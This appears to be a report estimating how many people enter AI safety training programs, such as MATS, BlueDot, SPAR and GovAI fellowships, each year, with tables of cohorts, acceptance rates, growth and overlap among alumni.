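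Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was an earlier program of the same kind. In late 2021 the Cambridge organizers cited it as an example of the technical training that people needed after a reading course. The estimates here omit it, so they understate the number of bootcamp seats around 2022.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, started an online course in 2024 to accompany its textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. *AISN #45* (2024), the center's newsletter reviewing the year, reported 240 participants but not how many finished. The course was larger than the two bootcamp programs' known 2026 intake combined (about 170 seats) but smaller than a typical BlueDot round in the same year.

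### Why courses dominate the totals

A single 2024 round of BlueDot's online course had about 400 students. GovAI, an AI policy research center, had a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowships in all of 2025, less than a fifth as many.

The comparison reverses when it is based on total hours. Seventy-four fellows working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks put in about 35,500 hours. Four hundred students spending five hours a week on a 12-week course would put in 24,000 hours if all of them finished, and the same number taking a 25-hour course would put in 10,000.

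Courses can grow quickly because they do not depend on research mentors. BlueDot's facilitators lead discussions from a set plan, and in 2024 it began hiring some of them as Teaching Fellows to run five to ten groups each, so one Fellow could teach several dozen students in a round. BlueDot expected its cost per student to fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024 as it ran courses more often. It also automated much of its administration, including parts of the application review.

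Jones wrote that the supply of facilitators had usually limited the number of places, including in the March 2024 round. The growth from 2023 to 2024 therefore reflects added capacity as well as rising interest, and in earlier years more people wanted to take a course than enrolled.

BlueDot also began to recruit through paid advertising. Its LinkedIn ads for the March 2024 course had poor results. For the June round, it tested several platforms and paid about £228 in LinkedIn advertising for each applicant it accepted. A jump in course enrollment may therefore come from a larger advertising budget, so it is weak evidence of a similar rise in the number of people trying to make a career in the field.

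## Organizers' records of research fellowships

Research fellowships are much smaller than courses, and their organizers have counted participants more closely. MATS has the longest record, with eleven cohorts between winter 2021–22 and autumn 2026. Older documents call the program SERI MATS and its fellows "scholars".

### MATS, cohort by cohort

MATS ran a pilot in winter 2021–22 and its first full-scale program the following summer. MATS's page *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and seven mentors for that program, and *Winter 2023* reports 58 fellows and 17 mentors for the next. The table covers later programs. Where MATS did not publish an acceptance rate, the last column shows fellows divided by applications.

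| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | 6–9, inferred | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | About 95, inferred | 33% |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | No figure | No figure |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 | 13% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 1,184 completed | 8% |
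| Winter 2024–25 | About 80 | No figure | 878 completed | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 completed | 7% (4.3% of first-stage applicants) |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | Over 50 | 1,296 completed | 7% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 2,203 first-stage | 5.7% received offers |
| Autumn 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* gives an acceptance rate of 15%, based on the 69 people who entered a remote training phase. After two mentors made a further selection, 60 people continued to the research phase, the stage used for the other rows. MATS's review of the following winter gives 20 mentors in the summary and 23 in the body. The summer 2024 figure comes from a note about the cohort on an alumni profile, MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. MATS (2025) put its two most recent programs at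 "~80-90 scholars", which is consistent with 90 in the summer and 80 in the winter.

The size of the pilot can be inferred from a 2024 survey of alumni of the first four MATS programs. MATS received 72 responses, which it described as 46% of the total. That implies 155 to 158 alumni. The three programs after the pilot had 149 fellows, so the pilot had about six to nine.

MATS's first nine cohorts add up to about 575 places, but MATS listed a total of 527 alumni in its call for autumn 2026. Fellows who returned for a second cohort or left early would explain some of the gap. The next call, for winter 2027, listed 631 alumni, an increase of 104. If the new total includes the summer 2026 cohort, the increase is 16 short of the 120 fellows MATS had planned for that cohort.

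### What limited the size of a cohort

MATS had more suitable applicants than places in every round for which it described its selection, so cohort size reflects budget and mentors more than interest in the field. In 2023, MATS lacked the money to give its mentors as many fellows as they wanted, so it divided the places according to how much it expected each additional fellow to achieve with a given mentor.

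The budget strongly affected the size of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. After asking alumni what stipend they would have accepted, MATS cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30. The saving paid for about 18 of the cohort's 63 fellows. At the old rate, the cohort would have had about 45, a quarter fewer than the previous summer.

More people offered to mentor than MATS could use. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to have about 80 places. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 prospective mentors for that round, of whom 57 took part. By winter 2026, MATS was accepting 27% of mentor applicants, down from 100% in summer 2022.

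The number of mentors at MATS has grown much faster than the number of fellows. The program had more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, though mentors in some of its groups supervise projects jointly. The program would have grown fourteenfold over those four years measured by mentors, but only fourfold measured by fellows.

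The in-person phase of MATS has also become longer, from eight weeks in 2022 and 2023 to ten in 2024 and 2025 and 12 in summer 2026. About three-quarters of fellows then continue for another six to 12 months in an extension phase. In January, MATS (2026) estimated that extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. Extensions do not add places, because the same people continue, but they mean that MATS supports considerably more people at any moment than are in its current cohort.

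### Two acceptance rates for one summer

Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, gave two acceptance rates for summer 2025 in a comment on his LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who submitted a first-stage application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. He gave a rate of 33% for summer 2022, the first round with open applications, but did not say which of the two groups it was based on.

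With 98 fellows, a rate of 4.3% implies about 2,300 first-stage applicants. The other rate can be checked against MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a page in an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data from May 2026. It lists 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, and 98 is 6.7% of 1,454. More than a third of the people who started an application therefore did not finish it.

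The acceptance rate, measured against completed applications, fell from 33% in 2022 to 13–15% in 2023 and about 8% in summer 2024. It stayed between 7% and 9% over the next three cohorts because the number of places grew roughly in line with applications.

#### The unsigned analysis

The analysis gives 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for the five cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2026. Its written conclusions are less reliable than its counts. In its education table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rises from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, but according to the text below the table, applicants were becoming less formally credentialed, with the bachelor's share rising and the doctoral share shrinking modestly. The doctoral share does drop to 8% in the fifth cohort, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%, so a quarter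 of the applicants have no recorded education level. Missing answers are a more likely cause of the drop than a loss of interest among people with doctorates.

The counts hold up better. The summer 2025 figure fits the rate that Kidd published separately, and a second page of the analysis repeats the summer 2026 figure after removing seven duplicate entries. This page, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows the 2,203 remaining applicants through the selection process:

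| Stage in summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a first-stage application | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to specific mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

After the first screen and before the mentor stage, MATS used language models to score applicants against written criteria. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS made offers to 5.7% of all applicants, or 15.7% of those who reached the mentors, so the round's acceptance rate depends on where the count begins.

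The five counts in the table do not all measure the same thing. The 2,210 for summer 2026 covers everyone who submitted the first form, which takes one or two hours, while the 1,454 for summer 2025 is consistent only with the smaller group who finished every stage. The comparable figure for summer 2025 is about 2,300. On that basis, the number of applicants was flat or slightly lower over the year, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to between 5% and 6%. The analysis instead describes the rise from 1,296 in winter to 2,210 in summer 2026 as substantial growth.

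### The effect of a third cohort

MATS still described itself as "twice-yearly" when it invited applications for summer 2025. In 2026 it added an autumn cohort, from September 28 to December 4, as part of what it called a shift to three fellowships a year.

Adding a cohort raises annual seats even if cohort size stays the same, as with ARENA's three rounds. A program that takes 100 fellows per cohort and goes from two cohorts to three trains 300 people a year instead of 200.

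MATS also enlarged its summer cohort in 2026. Counting each winter cohort in the year it ended, MATS had 118 seats in 2023, about 153 in 2024 and about 178 in 2025. The winter and summer cohorts of 2026 total 207 if the summer filled as planned, an increase of 16%. MATS did not give a cohort size in its autumn call. If the autumn cohort was as large as the winter one, the year's total was about 294, or 65% more than in 2025. If it matched the summer, the total was about 327. In either case, most of the growth in 2026 comes from the extra cohort.

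MATS's addition of a third cohort also affects comparisons between years. The largest cohort grew by 22% between 2025 and 2026 (from 98 to 120), while annual seats grew by about three times that percentage. Because the third cohort is a one-time addition, the next year's increase in seats will be smaller unless the cohorts themselves grow.

### Other fellowships

MATS has the longest series of any fellowship. The table lists the sizes and acceptance rates of some of the others, including two described earlier.

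| Program | Period | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Fall 2025 | 309 | 13–33%, depending on the number of projects a person applied to |
| Pivotal | 2024 | 15 | No figure |
| Pivotal | 2025 | 38 | No figure |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 cohort | About 25 | Typically about 3% |
| ERA | Summer 2026 | 24 | No figure |
| GovAI | 2025 | 74 | No figure |
| Anthropic Fellows | Fall 2025 | 32 | Under 1.6% |
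| Anthropic Fellows | Since early 2025 | Over 200 | No figure |

SPAR's fall 2025 round had more than three times as many participants as the MATS cohort that summer, partly because a remote, part-time program without stipends is easier to expand. Three-quarters of the "fellows" in a combined total would be part-time.

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, which grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In its call for summer 2026, Pivotal reported 129 alumni over seven cohorts, an average of 18 per cohort, and expected about 25 people in the next one. The 2025 figure covers a full year, so it is not directly comparable with the 25 expected in a single cohort. At an acceptance rate of 3%, a cohort of 25 implies roughly 800 applicants.

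ERA's fellowship covers technical safety, technical governance and AI governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* names all 24 participants, so readers can check the count. Its biographies of them show that several had already been through MATS, SPAR or another program.

Anthropic's program has grown quickly. In its call for a cohort starting in January, Anthropic reported that over 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025. Fellows stay for four months, so if the cohorts ran one after another, there would have been about five by fall 2026, averaging 40 or more people, compared with 32 in fall 2025. Anthropic now takes applications on a rolling basis, so cohorts may overlap, and it will become harder to assign fellows and applicants to a particular round.

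The table leaves out several similar programs, including LASR Labs, OpenAI's fellowship and Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which was already running alongside MATS in winter 2023–24. It therefore gives a minimum for the number of fellowship places and is too incomplete to show how fast the whole group is growing.

### Why applications are a poor measure of interest

Fellowship organizers often cite application numbers as evidence that interest in AI safety is rising. More people apply than the programs can accept. But because people apply to several programs at once, total applications overstate the number of applicants, and each program's acceptance rate understates a person's chance of getting into at least one.

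Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has 30 places. Every organizer receives 1,000 applications and reports an acceptance rate of 3%. If nobody gets two offers, 150 people find a place, or 15% of applicants. In general, with *N* people, *k* applications each and *P* places in total, the average program accepts *P* ÷ (*N* × *k*) of its applicants, while the share of people who find a place is *P* ÷ *N*, which is *k* times as large.

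If five more fellowships of the same size opened and the same 1,000 people applied to all ten, total applications would double from 5,000 to 10,000 with no new applicants. Each program would still report a 3% acceptance rate, but twice as many people would get a place. Pivotal puts acceptance rates at programs like its own at 1–5%, and one of its organizers has guessed that rates have stayed roughly constant for about two years because capacity has grown along with interest. Steady rates would fit equally well with a fixed group of people each sending more applications.

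The pools certainly overlap. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they would have done without the program, and one answered that they would have joined the Astra Fellowship. Organizers would need to compare lists of names to measure the overlap.

Application counts for one program can also include the same person several times. MATS lets people select more than one research track at its first stage, and the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 made 3,465 selections, so adding up the applicants to each track would overstate the number of people by 57%. MATS removes duplicates within a cohort, but someone who applied for the summer, autumn and following winter would be counted in all three cohorts' totals. Three rounds a year give rejected candidates more chances to reapply, and MATS lets applicants from earlier 2026 rounds sign in to pre-fill the form.

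Organizers also influence the number of applications. MATS's mentors used demanding questions to screen candidates in 2023, and MATS accepted that this would discourage some promising people from applying. It later shortened its first form, which most people now finish in one or two hours. In 2026, Pivotal reduced its main form to under an hour for most applicants, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a candidate it accepted, and published a calculator to help people decide whether applying is worth their time. These changes would raise the number of applications even if interest in the field stayed the same.

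Application totals can also undercount interested people, because those who expect to be rejected or cannot leave a job for three months may never apply.

### The dispute over quality

Kidd's post also began an argument over whether MATS had become less selective as it grew. He responded to the concern that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. He wrote that outreach might attract weaker candidates, but that grantmakers and second-stage programs such as ARENA and MATS could maintain high standards. He added that growth might not lower average quality, because most smart people do not yet work on AI safety, and that he expected a larger field to achieve more even if the average fell.

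A LessWrong commenter with experience of judging grant applications disagreed, arguing that rejected candidates learn to look like what selectors want and put pressure on the field to admit them, which makes every method of judging talent less reliable. Kidd answered that he had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants and that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. The critic thought it was obvious that the quality of the median participant had instead "gone down continuously" over the last few cohorts, and said that half of the fellows could not explain by the end of a program why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The critic conceded that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones, but said they would contribute less to the field.

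As evidence for his view, Kidd said the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3% for fellows and to 27% for mentors. He also said that fellows' ratings from mentors, later jobs and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had "consistently increased", though he had no charts ready. He thought the claim about half of the fellows was wrong, but agreed that the average fellow probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, which he considered good.

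The falling acceptance rate is the weakest part of this case. If a program admits the best 100 of 1,000 applicants and then another 1,000 weaker candidates apply, the same 100 people get in but the rate falls from 10% to 5%. The critic added that the argument assumed a falling rate, since more rejected candidates mean more people trying to game the selection. Kidd told another commenter that he had not offered the rate as proof on its own.

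Mentors' ratings are more relevant, but they do not clearly support either side. MATS (2026) reported in the summary of the unsigned analysis that, across the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 and the share of fellows rated as high quality stayed at roughly 25–35%. These figures show neither the consistent increase that Kidd described nor a continuous decline. However, different mentors rated each cohort, and the series starts after the early cohorts that the critic preferred.

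In three MATS cohorts, a high coding test score made an applicant more likely to be admitted but had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated that person's work. Rising scores therefore mean that MATS admitted people who did better on the test, not necessarily better researchers. All the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. With selection that imprecise, a lower acceptance rate may improve a cohort only slightly.

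Mentors' ratings are some evidence against the claim that fellows do not care about the risks. MATS reports that mentors in winter 2023–24 gave the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and gave 85% of fellows at least 6. A score of 5 described someone who was partly motivated but might change focus if the work became too inconvenient. This cohort probably came before the ones the critic had in mind, and a fellow can be committed without being able to explain the arguments.

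The critic thought ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that a growing number of mentors cared mainly about carrying out research rather than about strategy. He thought it made sense to match mentors' needs, because people can learn strategy on the job. The critic replied that many good researchers never develop a view of which problems matter most, so a program that follows their preferences will produce too few people who can lead.

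## Field-wide totals and a year-by-year table

The main published total for the whole field comes from Kairos and Constellation, in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (April 2026). They expected about 20 research fellowships to have 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, and counted about 300 more at seven fellowships for other work, including journalism, policy careers and founding organizations.

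The footnotes list all 27 programs. The research list has SPAR, MATS, AI Safety Camp, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, the Anthropic Fellows Program and 13 others. The total excludes courses and bootcamps such as BlueDot Impact, ARENA and ML4Good. The second list includes the Horizon fellowship for people going into US policy, the Tarbell fellowship for journalists and Pathfinder, Kairos's program for university organizers. The division between the two lists is not strict. Most Pathfinder fellows still intend to become researchers, according to the post, and Astra, on the research list, has a few places for people who want to recruit and train others.

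Kairos and Constellation did not publish a figure for any single program. Their research total came from a separate, unnamed analysis that combined public and private information with extrapolations from actual data up to late 2024. Anthropic's program started in 2025, so that data could not have covered it. They also did not say whether a part-time place counts the same as a full-time one, or whether they corrected for people who attend two programs. The simplest reading is that they counted each seat as one fellow.

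Kairos and Constellation had a reason to favor a large number, because they were arguing that training for researchers had outgrown training for everyone else and were announcing a program to correct this. But they also had first-hand figures for two of the programs on the list, since Kairos runs SPAR and Constellation runs Astra.

### SPAR's share of the total

SPAR's size affects the total more than any other program's. In January 2026, Kairos wrote in *Kairos's Quick takes* that the spring round would probably be the only one until fall, which implies two rounds in 2026. If each round has about 300 people, as the fall 2025 round did, SPAR would have about 600 fellows, or 24% to 30% of the total.

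The rounds have probably grown since then. Kairos wrote in a 2026 job advertisement that SPAR has more than 400 mentees per round. That fits SPAR's spring announcement of about 50% more projects than in the fall. Two rounds of 400 would make up 32% to 40% of the total.

SPAR mentees work five to 20 hours a week, or 60 to 240 hours over 12 weeks, compared with 480 for a full-time MATS fellow. Measured in hours, 800 SPAR places are therefore equivalent to between 100 and 400 MATS places. If Kairos and Constellation had weighted fellows by hours, their total would have been at least 400 lower.

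Figures from earlier sections, with some assumptions, allow a rough check of the total:

| Program | Places in 2026 | How the figure was reached |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 600–800 | Two rounds of 300 to 400 |
| MATS | 294–327 | Autumn cohort the size of the winter or the summer one |
| AI Safety Camp | About 175 | 29 planned projects of about six people |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 155 | Over 200 since early 2025, minus the 2025 cohorts |
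| GovAI | About 74 | Same as in 2025 |
| ERA | 24–48 | One or two cohorts of 24 |
| Pivotal | 25–50 | One or two cohorts of 25 |
| Sum | About 1,350–1,630 | |

The Anthropic figure comes from subtracting the 32 fellows of fall 2025 and the 10 to 15 planned for the company's pilot, assuming that those were the only cohorts that year.

The other 13 programs would need to supply between 370 and 1,150 fellows, or about 28 to 88 each. LASR Labs, one of the 13, takes only 12 to 16 people per cohort. The lower end of the estimate is therefore easy to believe. The upper end is possible only if several of the 13 are large programs whose organizers' counts are missing here.

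### How the estimate spread

The number had already changed meaning within the original post. Kairos and Constellation first forecast 2,000 to 2,500 seats for "this year alone", but later described the number as what the programs "produce" each year. An online bibliography lists the post under its first author, Topaz (2026), with an abstract in which the programs train "thousands of individuals annually".

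A review of the field's hiring needs, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, repeated the figure in its discussion of technical research and described it as the number of fellows expected to graduate. But the original list includes policy programs such as GovAI and the IAPS AI Policy Fellowship, and not everyone who starts a program finishes it. A later audit of 17 training programs credited the estimate to the review's author. These sources all depend on the same unpublished analysis, so they are one piece of evidence rather than several independent estimates.

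The review also includes a separate guess about governance. It covers roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, with a total number of graduates each year in the "mid-hundreds". If that means about 500, the average program would have 25 to 33 graduates a year. This is plausible, since GovAI had 74 fellows in 2025 and ERA's cohort of 24 in summer 2026 was only partly about governance.

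The guess is still weak evidence. Its author had been around AI safety for four months and was less certain about governance than about any other part of the review. Some of the programs offer governance mentors only in certain rounds, which made it hard even to count the programs. Adding the figure to the other totals would also count many of the same fellows twice, because GovAI and IAPS are on the research list that Kairos and Constellation used, and the Horizon and Talos policy fellowships are on their other list.

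Both estimates also depend on which programs the compiler knew about or chose to include. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post, has a grid of programs arranged by subject and difficulty. The grid includes at least four technical fellowships missing from both the Kairos and Constellation lists, among them ones run by OpenAI and the research center CHAI. The policy column adds RAND's TASP program, TechCongress and a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, among others. Some of these cover more than AI safety, and including them would raise the total without anyone new entering the field.

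### Other sources for a total

#### An earlier count

*Safety Research & Resources*, an unsigned wiki page with figures for 2025, gives a total of about 200 to 300 people trained a year, including only "50+" at SPAR. That total is far too low, because SPAR's fall 2025 round had 309 participants and MATS had about 178 that year, or about 487 seats at two programs.

The 2026 estimate of the field's training capacity is seven to twelve times the wiki's total from about a year earlier, mostly because the wiki's count left out programs and undercounted SPAR.

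#### Directories

Directories are the best record of which programs existed, but they do not include attendance. *Announcing aisafety.training* explains that AI Safety Support kept a list of programs for its free career coaching calls before making it public. Readers could submit missing programs. The list was a "living document", so a count for a past year would require a saved copy from that year. Its maintainers also warned that dates might be wrong for programs they had listed before the organizers announced a schedule.

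AISafety.com's staff record how hard each program is to enter and what it costs or pays, according to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*. They also maintain a list of recurring programs, which a researcher could use to find organizers to contact for participant numbers.

The site's newsletter may be more useful for history. Robertson (2024) announced it in May 2024, in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, as a single weekly email covering newly announced events and programs. Back issues would let a researcher count the rounds organizers announced each year from then on. That count would include rounds that were later canceled, and a bootcamp for 20 would count the same as a course for 400.

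#### Grant records

Most of the money for these programs comes from a few funders, and the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of its staff, mentions grants to MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, university groups, a careers service and conferences. Open Philanthropy used the same category, "capacity-building", for training programs, magazines and podcasts. The total of grants in this category would therefore include all kinds of spending on the field's growth, only part of which pays for places in entry programs.

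Even a grant to a training organization can't be converted into a number of participants. Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 to cover two years. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising page for a program in Cape Town, gives the cost of one fellow as about $20,500. At that price, $50 million would pay for about 2,400 fellows. But SPAR mentees receive no stipend, and Kairos plans to spend the money on a wider range of projects, including incubating new organizations.

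The Cape Town page is one of the few funding records that give a number of places. It lists money for six planned places at the time, but does not record whether all six fellows finished. The program is missing from both the Kairos and Constellation lists.

#### Organizers' totals and old web pages

Organizers' summary statements report numbers of people rather than money, but the numbers are round and combine several programs. In autumn 2025, Kairos reported training over 600 people in its first year. Its 2026 advertisement gives a total of more than 1,000 in just under two years. The difference of about 400 is no larger than one SPAR round, but Kairos also ran workshops and Pathfinder in those months, so "more than 1,000" must be a loose minimum. Subtracting one total from the other therefore does not give a year's intake.

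Some organizations name every participant. ERA lists its fellows in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and on its summer page, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists its own in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Readers can count the names only if the organization keeps its old pages online or someone else has saved them.

Archived pages are a limited source. One saved MATS page lists alumni with their cohorts, including one who took part in both summer 2022 and winter 2023, but it is a collection of testimonials and covers only alumni whom MATS chose to feature.

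### Seats by year, 2015 to 2026

The table brings together the organizers' figures from the previous sections. An "(e)" marks an estimate, an inference or a plan. "Gap" means there is no usable annual count for that kind of program. A dash means no program of that kind appears in these records, although one may have existed.

| Year | Workshops | Courses | Bootcamps | Mentored projects | Research fellowships |
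|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14+ (e) | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | About 37 (e) | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | About 14 (e) | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 105–150 (e) | – | – | 47 | – |
| 2019 | 105–150 (e) | – | – | 28 | – |
| 2020 | Gap | – | – | 24 | – |
| 2021 | Gap | 168 | Gap | 22 | – |
| 2022 | Gap | 342–400 (e) | Gap | 56 | 37–40 (e) |
| 2023 | Gap | 900 | Gap | 79 | 118 |
| 2024 | Gap | 2,200–3,500 (e) | Gap | 146 | About 168 (e) |
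| 2025 | Gap | 2,600–3,250 (e) | Gap | 496 | About 335 (e) |
| 2026 | Gap | 2,600–3,250 (e) | About 170 (e) | 575–975 (e) | 500–530 (e) |

The workshop figures up to 2019 are based on an assumed 14 participants in every MIRI Summer Fellows Program. In at least some later years, workshops took place but their participants are missing from the figures. For example, Kairos runs several workshops a year for students in Oxford, Boston and Berkeley through its Global Challenges Project, but its advertisement does not give attendance.

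The course column covers the 2021 Cambridge seminar and BlueDot Impact. It counts people accepted in 2021 and includes BlueDot's biosecurity students from 2023. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are a two-year average, because BlueDot's totals do not show how many people joined each year. The known rounds at AIS Collab Germany and the Center for AI Safety would add no more than about 300 seats to any year.

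ARENA's six rounds before 2026 are missing from the bootcamp column, because without their dates it is impossible to divide them among the years.

The mentored projects column includes AI Safety Camp for every year and SPAR only from fall 2025. The higher figure for 2026 assumes that the fall round matched the spring one. The fellowship column starts with MATS alone and adds Pivotal in 2024, GovAI and Anthropic in 2025, and ERA in 2026, but it has no GovAI figure for 2026. Each MATS winter cohort is counted in the year it ended.

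### Growth by kind of program

A growth rate calculated from the last two columns would be wrong because the number of programs in them changes. Research fellowships appear to double between 2024 and 2025, from about 168 seats to 335, but MATS grew by only 16%. Most of the rest of the increase came from adding GovAI's 74 fellows, and GovAI described 2025 as a record, so it had fellows in earlier years too. The mentored-project column more than triples in the same year because SPAR is added to it, while AI Safety Camp grew by 28%.

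Following one program at a time avoids this problem. Each of these three has the longest annual record of its kind:

| Program | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact (courses) | +125% to +163% | +144% to +289% | No annual figure | No annual figure |
| AI Safety Camp (mentored projects) | +41% | +85% | +28% | About −6% (e) |
| MATS (research fellowship) | About +200% (e) | +30% | +16% | +65% to +84% (e) |

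The three series rise and slow at different times. MATS participation tripled in 2023, mostly because that year had two full-sized cohorts while 2022 had one and a small pilot. It grew again in 2026 with the addition of a third cohort. AI Safety Camp had the most participants in 2024, and its estimated fall in 2026 is too small to be reliable, since the estimate could be off by dozens of participants.

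BlueDot's annual intake may have risen or fallen after 2024. If it took in 2,200 people in 2024, the annual average for 2025 and 2026 was at least 3,250, a rise of at least 48%. If it took in 3,500, the average could have been as low as 2,600, a fall of 26%. The comparison with 2023 is more reliable, since growth from 900 people that year to an average of 2,600 to 3,250 in 2025 and 2026 is about 53% to 67% a year.

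Bootcamps have no growth rate at all, because only 2026 has a figure.

#### Why one combined rate misleads

The three series total 1,097 seats in 2023 and between 2,499 and 3,799 in 2024, an increase of 128% to 246%. The combined growth rate is close to BlueDot's because BlueDot supplied 82% of the seats in 2023. MATS grew by 30% in the same year, so applying the combined rate to fellowships would overstate their growth at least fourfold.

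If MATS had closed in 2024, the combined total would still have risen by at least 114%. The growth rate therefore reflects the availability of short online courses and shows almost nothing about how many people get full-time research training.

The starting year also affects the growth rate, especially for small programs. AI Safety Camp grew from 47 seats in 2018 to 187 in 2025, or about 22% a year. Measured from its low of 22 seats in 2021, it grew about 71% a year. Both rates use correct figures, so an organizer could honestly report either to donors.

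### Programs that closed

The record overrepresents programs that survived. Organizers publish numbers mainly when they are recruiting or raising money, and stop when a program ends. The oldest program on the 2026 audit's list of 17 is AI Safety Camp, founded in 2018. Kairos and Constellation likewise started from programs that were running or expected to run in 2026. Neither list includes the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops or Redwood Research's bootcamp.

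Leaving out closed programs makes growth look much faster. In 2019, AI Safety Camp had 28 seats, and the MIRI and CFAR workshops brought the year's total to between 133 and 178. By 2025, mentored projects and research fellowships had at least 831 seats, which is about 30 times the camp's 2019 figure but five to six times the total for all programs known to have run that year.

The recent figures are also incomplete. Fourteen of the 20 research fellowships on the Kairos and Constellation list have no 2026 figure in the table, and several of those were already running in 2025. The real increase since 2019 could be larger than sixfold, though any workshop or summer school missing from the 2019 count would lower it.

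## How many participants are counted more than once

Annual totals for entry programs count places, so they include some people two or three times. AI Safety Camp's records show an average of 1.11 places per person, but they include repeat attendance only at that camp. People who move between programs are harder to trace because each organizer keeps its own list. The broadest evidence comes from someone outside the programs who went through alumni profiles on LinkedIn.

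### Alumni of nine fellowships

The compiler, probably working in the summer of 2025, read more than 600 profiles by hand and published the results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The profiles belong to current participants and alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones that could lead directly into a job. Besides the programs already described, the nine include Apart Labs and PIBBS, a research fellowship for people who have or nearly have a doctorate. The compiler counted how many people had also done another fellowship, before or after, including ones outside the nine such as SPAR, AI Safety Camp or ARENA.

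| Fellowship | Profiles | Did one before | Did one after | Did one before, after or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 45 (20.6%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) | 20 (32.3%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) | 11 (21.2%) |
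| PIBBS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 | 1 (4.8%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |
| Published total | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) |

The "before" and "after" totals add up to 152, which is 13 more than the 139 people who did another fellowship. Those 13 people did one both before and after, so they did at least three in total. Together, the 647 people filled at least 799 seats, an average of at least 1.23 each.

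The compiler thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. Ryan Kidd of MATS disagreed and compared it to undergraduates doing several internships. Another commenter described a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. Someone else wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant.

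#### Feeders and destinations

ERA looks like a feeder for other programs, since 17 of its alumni went on to another fellowship and only eight had come from one. MATS looks more like a destination, with 33 people arriving from another program and 15 leaving for one. The MATS imbalance is unlikely to be chance, since a random split would be that uneven about one time in a hundred. The evidence for ERA is weaker, because its imbalance would occur by chance about one time in ten.

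People also move in the other direction. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS quoted someone who joined a project at AI Safety Camp and an introductory fellowship after MATS.

The most common direct moves were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people for each pair. Nine people moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, seven between MATS and ARENA, six between MATS and ERA, and four between MATS and Talos. For GovAI, the counts were nine with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. Five people moved directly between Apart Labs and SPAR. GovAI has about half as many profiles as MATS, so the governance programs exchange a larger share of their people.

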